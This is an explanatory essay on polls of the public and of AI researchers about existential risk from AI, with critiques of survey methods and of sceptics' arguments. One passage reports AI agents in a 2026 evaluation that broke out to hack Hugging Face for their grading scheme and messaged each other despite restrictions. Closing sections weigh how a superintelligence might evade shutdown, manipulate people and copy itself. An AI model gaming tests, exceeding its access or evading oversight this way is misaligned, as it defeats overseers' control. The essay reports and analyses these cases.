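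Support for a pause also depends on how many choices a poll offers. *Politico*'s pollsters offered two main options, and 48% of people thought AI was already good enough and wanted to pause development, while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac University offered four, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. Many people who choose a pause from two options would presumably choose a slowdown if they could.

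Some answers are hard to reconcile. In the October 2025 poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, yet most also thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity. A few may have been thinking of terrorists using AI-designed viruses. Others had probably never considered the two questions together.

### Jobs and electricity bills

Theusch, the truck driver, mentioned *The Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. In a survey by Gallup (2026), 79% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. A YouGov survey about technology in general found that 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race.

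Americans don't always worry more about losing jobs to AI than about extinction, however. In June 2025, 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, while only 35% of workers were concerned about losing their own jobs or hours to it, according to YouGov. People seem to expect AI to take mostly other people's jobs. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, Fortune reports.

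Of the public's worries about AI, electricity bills have had the clearest effect on how people vote. Axios observed that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Votes are better evidence than poll answers because they have consequences, but nobody could vote on extinction, so the results don't show whether people worry more about it or about data centres.

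### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in rich countries with many daily users of AI tended to fear more for the future, a finding Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

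Using AI more might make people more afraid of it, or people in rich countries might have more to lose. US data give some support to the first idea. In April 2023, 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But young people were also twice as concerned as people over 65, and they probably use AI more, so age could explain much of the gap. These international surveys asked about general feelings, and people in a country can be generally excited about AI even if many of them think it might be deadly.

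### A lecture at Harvard

Polls show that opinion has changed but not why. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the effect of hearing the argument. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes. One of his objections was that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

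Before and after the event, attendees used their phones to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change because the median can only move a whole range at a time. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

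Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are far too few to show that experts find the argument weaker.

The main limit is that the audience chose to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. An audience with no interest in the subject might have changed their views less, or might have changed them more because the argument was new to them. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so some people may have raised their answers out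 of politeness to the speaker, who was one of the study's two researchers. Nobody asked them again a month later. If a single evening can move newcomers this much, polls taken just after Coxon's posts may partly have measured a reaction that would fade.

### How politicians responded

On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In a *Politico* poll under way that day, 60% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. About half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of this were sincere, and 26% thought they were marketing their products.

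Trump later softened, though he still opposed robust regulation. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. In AP-NORC's October poll, two thirds of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, though few thought either party would do it better. About half considered competition with China highly important, but far more wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

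Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, went much further and proposed a ban on superintelligence. In September he invited other senators to a briefing on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers". Polls can't easily show whether the public agrees with him. CBS News found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, but people asked about "AI" may be thinking of the chatbots on their phones, which a ban on superintelligence wouldn't affect.

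## How many AI researchers are worried, and how much?

Letters, essays and resignations show that some AI researchers are afraid, but people who sign letters may not be typical of their field. Surveys are a better guide, and the two largest seem to contradict each other. In 2023 the median researcher in one survey gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In 2024 only 3% of researchers in another survey named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

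### What AI Impacts asked

Etzioni's 2016 poll had asked researchers only about when superintelligence would arrive. That same year, Katja Grace of AI Impacts began a series of surveys that also asked whether advanced AI would turn out well or badly. She and her colleagues wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and received 352 replies in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2023 they added more conferences and a journal, and received 2,778 replies.

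Nearly everyone answered two questions about extreme outcomes. In one of them, they had to assume that HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist at some point, and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

For the other, they gave a probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace's team wrote three versions of this question and assigned them at random. The general version asked about "future AI advances" causing this outcome. The control version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. The last version was the general one with a limit of 100 years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported these results for 2023:

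| Outcome | Replies | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out extremely badly | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The question about losing control of AI got higher answers than the general question about AI advances, in both 2022 and 2023. It should have got lower ones, because if people lose control of AI and die out, AI advances have caused it, so the control version covers only some of the disasters that the general version covers. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently changed the answers. As in YouGov's poll about the end of the human race, naming a cause seems to make a disaster easier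 to imagine.

The 5% covers disempowerment as well as extinction, though newspapers often shorten it to "a 5% chance of human extinction". A world in which machines made every decision and kept people as comfortable pets would count as disempowerment, even if nobody died. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace acknowledges that respondents may have given only a small part of their 5% to literal extinction. Some of them wrote comments about other disasters.

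### Why the mean is three times the median

On the general question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A few high answers can produce a gap like this. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16% because the two highest answers contribute 115 of the 160 points in the total. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 75%, the mean would drop to 10.5% and the median would stay at 5%.

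The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who regards every researcher as equally likely to be right and wants a single probability to act on. But the mean is reliable only if the extreme answers are, because a person who types 75% after half a minute's thought adds as much to it as fifteen people who type 5%.

Neither number shows how much the researchers disagree. The middle half of the real answers spanned 19 percentage points, the same as in the invented list, where it runs from 1% to 20%. Grace and colleagues concede that when answers vary this much, few of them can be close to the truth.

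Many researchers are also hopeful and fearful at the same time. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. 55% of researchers thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Apparently many of them think the public worries for the wrong reasons or worries too much.

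### University College London's 3%

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London (UCL), in a department that studies science and its place in society. Unlike AI Impacts, they weren't seeking forecasts. In June and July 2024 they emailed people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020. This was a wider group than AI Impacts had approached, because it included scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. The final sample was 4,260 people in 92 countries, about three quarters of them at universities or research organisations.

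One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", with a blank space for the answer. The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories. No worry dominated:

| Greatest worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
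| Nothing | 1.4% |

More researchers were worried about people exaggerating what AI can do than about AI ending humanity. One respondent, whose answer the team classified under malicious use, ruled out a rogue superintelligence and blamed people who would use far stupider AI for their own benefit.

The 3.4% is somewhat too low as a measure of how many people had the subject of this debate in mind. The team had a separate category for alignment and control, the failure of which is the usual explanation of how an existential catastrophe would happen. It also had categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). All five add up to 12%, but the team could put one answer in up to three categories, so the total probably counts some people more than once. Some of the answers may also have been about nearer problems. The true share is therefore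 probably between 4% and 12%, and even at 12%, the great majority were most worried about something else.

About half of the researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The doubters were five times as likely to name hype.

The researchers were much more optimistic about AI than the British public. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of them saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. In a British government survey, 28% of the public saw more risks.

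### How both results can be true

If 45 out of 100 researchers put the chance of extinction or something like it at 1%, 30 put it at 5%, and 25 put it at 20%, the median is 5%.

If each of them were asked for their single greatest worry, the forty-five who said 1% would name misinformation, jobs or bias. So would the thirty who said 5%, because deepfakes are already here and they think there is a 95% chance that the catastrophe will never happen. Of the twenty-five most worried, eighteen think any catastrophe is a long way off and would be more concerned about what criminals will do with AI in the meantime. Of the other seven, three would name existential risk and four would name control.

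AI Impacts would correctly report that 55 of these 100 people see at least a 5% chance of disaster, and the UCL team would correctly report that three of them worry most about existential risk.

AI Impacts found a similar pattern in 2023, when Grace's team asked researchers how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and the manipulation of public opinion came second with 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals was not among the top five. But every one of the eleven developments drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30% of researchers.

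Still, it is odd to give extinction a 5% chance and then say that hype worries you more. A 5% chance that AI will kill eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths. Some researchers may think the danger is centuries away, or have disempowerment in mind rather than death. Others may type "5%" when they mean "unlikely, but who knows?" The UCL answers are some evidence for this last explanation, because researchers who firmly believed that AI might well kill everyone would probably mention it more often when asked what worries them about AI.

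The UCL team drew a bolder conclusion. RAI UK's article about their survey is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. This goes too far, because a question about someone's greatest worry can't show that they are unconcerned about everything else. The same reasoning would imply that more than 95% of AI researchers are unconcerned about bias, which is implausible.

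### Who didn't answer?

Most of the researchers who received either survey ignored it. O’Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started. Their own figures allow three different rates:

| UCL survey | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Analysed | 4,260 | 4.3% |

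The team analysed only completed surveys from people who had also ticked a consent box, which removed a fifth of those who finished.

AI Impacts compares its 15% response rate in 2023 with UCL's 4%. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the 15% includes everyone who answered any question, while the 4% includes only people whose responses the UCL team analysed. If we count only people who reached the end of the survey, the rates were about 14% and 5%. AI Impacts still had a considerably higher rate, probably in part because it paid people and sent many reminders.

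A low response rate matters only if the people who reply differ from the people who don't. Suppose 100 researchers receive the AI Impacts survey, 15 reply, and eight of these give at least a 5% chance of disaster. The true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the other 85 agree with them, to 93%, if all of them do. Narrowing that range takes other evidence about who replied.

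The invitation to Grace's survey described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, so few people could have chosen to take part because they were worried about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so the extinction questions didn't drive many people away. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

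Her team also found that women were about two thirds as likely to reply as researchers in general and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher chances of disaster, so their missing replies would have made the result too low.

Her best evidence comes from researchers who had previously thought little or not at all about the social impact of such machines. Their median was also 5%. They are unlikely to have filled in a long survey to warn about a subject they had barely considered, so a large turnout of activists can't explain the result.

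But the option for people who had thought least about the subject gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example. If researchers who chose it say 5%, they are reporting a first impression, and it is hard to see why that should count for much more than any other clever person's. The finding makes it more likely that the survey measured what AI researchers in general would say, but less likely that their answers are considered judgments.

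### Does the question create the worry?

The AI Impacts survey has attracted much criticism, including from Thomas Dietterich, a member of the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes the complaint that the framing of the questions may lead researchers who have never considered extinction to suppose that its probability can't be zero. Scientific American also noted the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. Two funders of work on AI risk, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the survey.

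Grace replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. She also says that her team had no need to please its funders, because money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that her team distorted the results, but it doesn't address the milder charge that people who worry about extinction will naturally choose to ask about it. Every survey team has to choose its questions, though, and O'Donovan and colleagues also had a view. They called their 3% a "corrective" to work on AI safety that emphasises speculative risks.

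The critics' main objection to AI Impacts is that it treats researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't tell someone what will happen to civilisation, and asking for a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. Grace largely agrees that the numbers are unreliable. She defends the survey by saying that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that even rough guesses disprove this. She is right about that, and it is a much more modest use of the survey than quoting 5% as the risk.

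#### Percentages and "1 in X"

A more troubling result comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and her team discuss. Karger's team asked college graduates about existential risks from AI. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly a million times lower. For scale, a probability a million times lower than 5% is 1 in 20 million.

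If AI researchers are this easily swayed, we can learn hardly anything from the 5%. People asked for a percentage may think in whole numbers, and the lowest one above zero, 1%, is already a large risk of extinction.

AI Impacts argues that a person who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers answered 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as clumsy attempts to write a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. One would expect lower numbers from them if they had come across the odds of other rare disasters. Grace also knew of only one study that had found such an effect.

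These are good reasons to think that most researchers who say 5% don't really mean one in a million, but they are weaker evidence that the researchers have a stable number in mind. The lightning example could also lower estimates, just as a box for percentages could raise them. The obvious next step is to give each version of the question to half of a large group of AI researchers.

AI researchers' answers about the future seem to shift with the wording of the question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do all human tasks, and others when machines would be able to do all human occupations. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, yet the date for occupations was almost 70 years later.

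### What smaller surveys add

Other surveys besides those by AI Impacts and UCL have asked different groups different questions. Grace's and O'Donovan's teams describe several of them. The response rate is in brackets where the number of people invited is known.

| Year | Who answered | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Authors at two top conferences | 524 (20%) | Median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome |
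| 2022 | Researchers on computers and language | 327 (5%) | 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century |
| 2023 | US computer science professors | 216 | 72% optimistic about where AI will end up, 17% pessimistic |
| 2025 | AI scientists | 2,352 (8%) | 41% saw both high risks and high benefits |
| 2025 | AAAI survey | 475 | 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI |

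The 2019 median is the lowest of its kind, though it comes from researchers who published at the same two conferences that AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 and 2022. The difference between 2% and 5% may mean little when people are guessing.

Karger's team also ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. The AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. The tournament gives a more direct estimate of extinction than the AI Impacts survey does, because its question didn't include disempowerment. But so few AI experts took part that the true median could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.5% to 10%.

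Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their conclusions and their reasons for them. The experts fell into two camps, those who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Of the experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the argument that AI is dangerous. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

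People who worry about AI tend to like this finding because it suggests that their opponents haven't heard the argument. That may be part of the explanation, but people who find a danger implausible seldom read much about it, so their lack of worry may have come first. The finding therefore doesn't show that learning the argument would change their minds. Still, when an AI researcher dismisses the risk, it is worth asking whether they know the argument for it.

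Researchers closer to the most advanced systems were more worried about the automation of AI research. For a 2026 study, interviewers spoke to 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, and 20 of them named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at universities were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive progress. The interviewers chose whom to approach, so 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole field.

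The highest figure comes from people who work on AI safety full time. In February 2026, 59 leaders in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of an existential catastrophe, five times the median answer to AI Impacts' general question. They have spent more time on the arguments than almost anyone, but most people who thought the risk was tiny would never have chosen that career, so a high figure is to be expected from this group. One critic also complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared the same outlook, and had given them memos to read before the vote.

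### Has the worry grown?

Between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Hinton and Bengio announced that they had changed their minds. Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2023, the same as in 2016 and 2022. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, though on the general question about extinction or disempowerment it stayed at about 16%.

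So the famous reversals of 2023 weren't part of a wave of new fear across the field, at least not by that October. In 2016, when Etzioni wrote that experts saw no threat, the median researcher in Grace's survey already gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Grace's team also gave some respondents a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced machine will do exactly what you ask for and not what you want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems, so many of them seem to have seen it as a serious problem for later.

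Most of these surveys are now badly out of date. Tech Brew pointed out that the UCL team asked its questions before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The survey also predates AI agents doing much of the coding at the leading companies. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in late 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon", and they do not seem to have appeared since.

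One sign of a recent change is a new survey that Sandle (2026) reported on in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Earlier surveys had found less support for slowing down. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. In the UCL survey a year later, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour.

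The questions are different, which makes it hard to tell whether the share really rose from about a third to more than half, though a rise that large would fit with the events of the summer and autumn of 2026. A researcher could be happy with fast progress in AI for medicine and still want the few companies that train the largest models to slow down. Progress was also much faster in 2026 than in 2023, so someone whose ideal speed hadn't changed could have moved from "faster" to "slower". And a researcher could want to slow down because of lost jobs or cyberattacks, without fearing extinction.

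## Why do other AI scientists reject the fear?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in April 2024 that it was "very unlikely and speculative" that AI would get out of control and destroy humanity. She also doubted that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, and said the whole idea distracts from more important things. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her as an example of a scepticism that is common in the media but has seldom been tested by academics.

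Mitchell made several objections in a few sentences, and any one of them could be right even if the others are wrong. A superhuman machine might be harmless. It might be dangerous but a century away. Or it might be dangerous and fairly near, but matter less this year than biased software that decides who gets a loan.

LeCun denies the risk itself when he says that machines will have only the goals we build into them. So do people who say that a machine couldn't take over by intelligence alone. Someone who calls current methods a dead end denies only that the danger is near. The view that AI is a "normal technology" is also mostly about timing, since it implies that people will have decades to adapt. The complaint that the fear is a distraction is about priorities, and someone with a p(doom) of 5% could still make it.

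### Would machines want power?

LeCun thinks that people confuse intelligence with the will to dominate. He argues that humans got this will from evolution and that machines won't have it unless engineers build it in. His argument has some merit, since physicists are more intelligent than most people but rarely try to seize power.

Bostrom would agree with much of it, since his orthogonality thesis implies that an intelligent machine need not want power for its own sake. But the same thesis weakens Mitchell's objection. If intelligence brings neither good nor bad goals with it, we can't count on a superintelligence to care about our values.

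The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon defended a view closer to Mitchell's in 2022. They argued that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine could outwit humanity only if it had general intelligence, the kind that lets people reflect on anything, including their own aims. But it would need only skill at reaching a fixed goal to go on making paperclips whatever happens. A machine with general intelligence might question whether paperclips are worth making and stop.

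An AI built to make paperclips might question that goal, but it would have to judge the question by its existing standard, which favours paperclips. Similarly, many people understand the arguments for vegetarianism and still eat meat.

The real disagreement with LeCun is about instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with harmless goals would seek power as a means to achieve them. His answer is to give machines better goals. CoinGeek reports that he would encode "moral character" into them, to govern them as law and morality govern people. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that developers can already fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. But training a model to refuse to explain how to make a bomb is easier than training it to have good goals. According to Hubinger, Anthropic does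 not yet have a plan for training a superintelligence to have good goals.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Some agents also used an old wiki to message each other, despite restrictions on doing so. LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told her, and he blamed "leaky" test environments.

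He is right that the agents showed no desire for power. He is probably also right that better test environments would have contained them, since Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the attack. But if breaking into another company to look for the marking scheme counts as doing what the agents were asked, then a machine can do what it was asked and still cause harm. As far as anyone has reported, no engineer gave the agents a drive to hack Hugging Face. Hacking it was a useful step towards a good score, which is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. The incident is evidence against the idea that machines have only the sub-goals people choose for them, though it doesn't show that agents would resist being switched off.

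#### Is it all just bad engineering?

LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at the French research institute Inria, made the same point. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a general version of this objection, which they call the argument from human frailty:

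1. AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious.
2. So we can reduce the threat by dealing with those failings.
3. We have good reasons to deal with them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying scenarios in which AI takes over.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Engineers have to study explosions to build a safe chemical plant, and somebody has to study how AI could escape control to know which kinds of carelessness matter most. The critic could reply that every possible disaster involves some human failing because people built the machine, but then the first step of the argument is true and useless. The argument also assumes that people can correct their failings in time. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely that at least one leading expert must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt that humanity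 can manage the problem.

In Seoul, LeCun said that with proper standards AI would be safer to develop than jet aircraft. Jets became extremely safe partly because investigators studied the crashes and engineers fixed the faults. That method works only if people can try again after a failure. LeCun thinks they could with AI, because he expects it to improve gradually in one field after another, without an all-powerful system suddenly appearing. His confidence about safety therefore depends heavily on his view of how fast AI will advance.

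### Are current methods a dead end?

LeCun told an audience in April 2026 that "AI sucks". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". He asks why machines can pass the bar exam and win mathematical Olympiads when we still have no household robots and no cars that learn to drive as quickly as a teenager. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, he concludes that we are "missing something big". He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is trying to find what is missing.

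Many researchers share his doubts. In AAAI's 2025 survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Two days after Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Cal Newport was blunter in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He wrote that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible, and that we are "many, many key technical innovations away". He dismissed the hope that models will find those innovations themselves as a story futurists have told since the 1960s. That story is Good's, but we can't judge from its age whether it is false.

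At the end of 2026, LeCun's objection is still half right about driving. Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November, according to Fortune, but they needed far more practice than a teenager does to learn to drive.

His view of AI reasoning has held up much less well. In Seoul he said that today's AI merely replays what humanity already knows, except in mathematics and software, which is a very large exception. In October 2026 OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so it was not replaying a proof that people already had. Mathematics and software are also two of the main skills that AI research requires. A system that can't load a dishwasher might therefore still be able to help design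 a successor that might be able to load one.

The better evidence for the objection now comes from open-ended tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between these tasks and those with answers that a computer can check, on which models have improved very quickly. Their research project had leading agents write AI research papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". A computer can check a proof at once, so a model can practise on millions of problems, but it may take years to learn whether a research question was worth asking. Such slow feedback could hold AI back for a long time, but the researchers don't claim that it will. They plan to repeat the test with each generation of models.

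Jordan rejects the idea of superintelligence more completely, and calls it science fiction. Asked about Hinton, he said Hinton believes we have worked out how the brain functions, can reproduce it in silicon, and can combine what all the copies learn. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," he said. But Hinton's weight-sharing argument doesn't require anyone to understand the brain, and companies already train large models by combining what copies learn. Jordan didn't discuss the weak step in Hinton's argument, which is the inference that a system that knows a great deal would be dangerous.

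Even if current methods do fail, that would only delay machines smarter than humans. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun himself as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". If something big is missing, people are looking for it, and the objection is reassuring only until AMI Labs or somebody else finds it.

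### What if AI is a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, offered a different reason for calm in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species. A few months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't claiming that AI is unimportant. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, adds the car to the list.

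They mainly argue that an invention changes the world only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not get most of the benefit of electric motors until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan point out that AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials would still take years. If a drug takes five years to find and seven to test, an AI that found it instantly would get it to patients in seven years instead of twelve.

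This objection is strong against people who expect AI to cure nearly every disease by 2030, but weaker against the fear of losing control. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens complains that Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI is like past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. The complaint is fair, because we can't predict what something will do from how fast it spreads. Rabbits took decades to spread across Australia and still did great damage there.

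Hospitals, regulators and cautious managers also only slow down people who need their permission. An AI agent that breaks out of a test can act without anyone adopting it. An AI company that finds a better way to train models can start using it the same week, without the kind of trial a new drug needs.

Narayanan answers the point about AI research in a note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does. He argues that automating tasks is several steps short of an intelligence explosion. When AI began to write nearly all the code at many software companies, they shipped products only moderately faster and still needed engineers. He expects the same in research, with AI doing the tasks people can specify and people doing the essential work in between that is hard to specify. He therefore thinks progress will still be limited by how fast people work.

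Narayanan calls this human bottleneck "essential for remaining in control". He thinks a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, could upset the balance, and that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. He and Pachocki both worry about the closed loop but disagree about how close it is. The bottleneck offers only modest reassurance if companies have strong reasons to remove it, and OpenAI is already directing its research towards AI that improves itself.

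### Can intelligence alone take over the world?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a veteran critic of deep learning, asks how machines would kill everyone even if they were superintelligent and trying to take over. Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that he had never seen anyone who fears AI answer this question "with nuance and sophistication", and he found the extinction story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak. The question is a good one because people live in submarines, on remote islands and in Antarctic bases, and even a plague that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany.

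Dhanya Sridhar and three other AI researchers argued in *Noema* magazine in 2023 that a superintelligence would have a practical reason to keep people alive, because it would need them to supply its electricity, make its chips and build its data centres. If it killed them, it would soon stop running. It could do without people only if the economy were fully automated. No such economy exists, and humanity would have many opportunities to decide against building one.

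Swoboda and colleagues call these opportunities *checkpoints*. People can refuse to build a superintelligence, to give it the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy, or to give it access to weapons. If all that fails, they can try to switch it off. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, relied on switching it off in 2016 when he asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.

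Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are nearly useless, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, manipulate people and leave copies of itself in many places. But they infer much of this from the definition of superintelligence alone. A machine could be far better than any person at persuasion and still fail to persuade a suspicious guard, and however intelligent it was, it would need workers or robots to run a chip factory.

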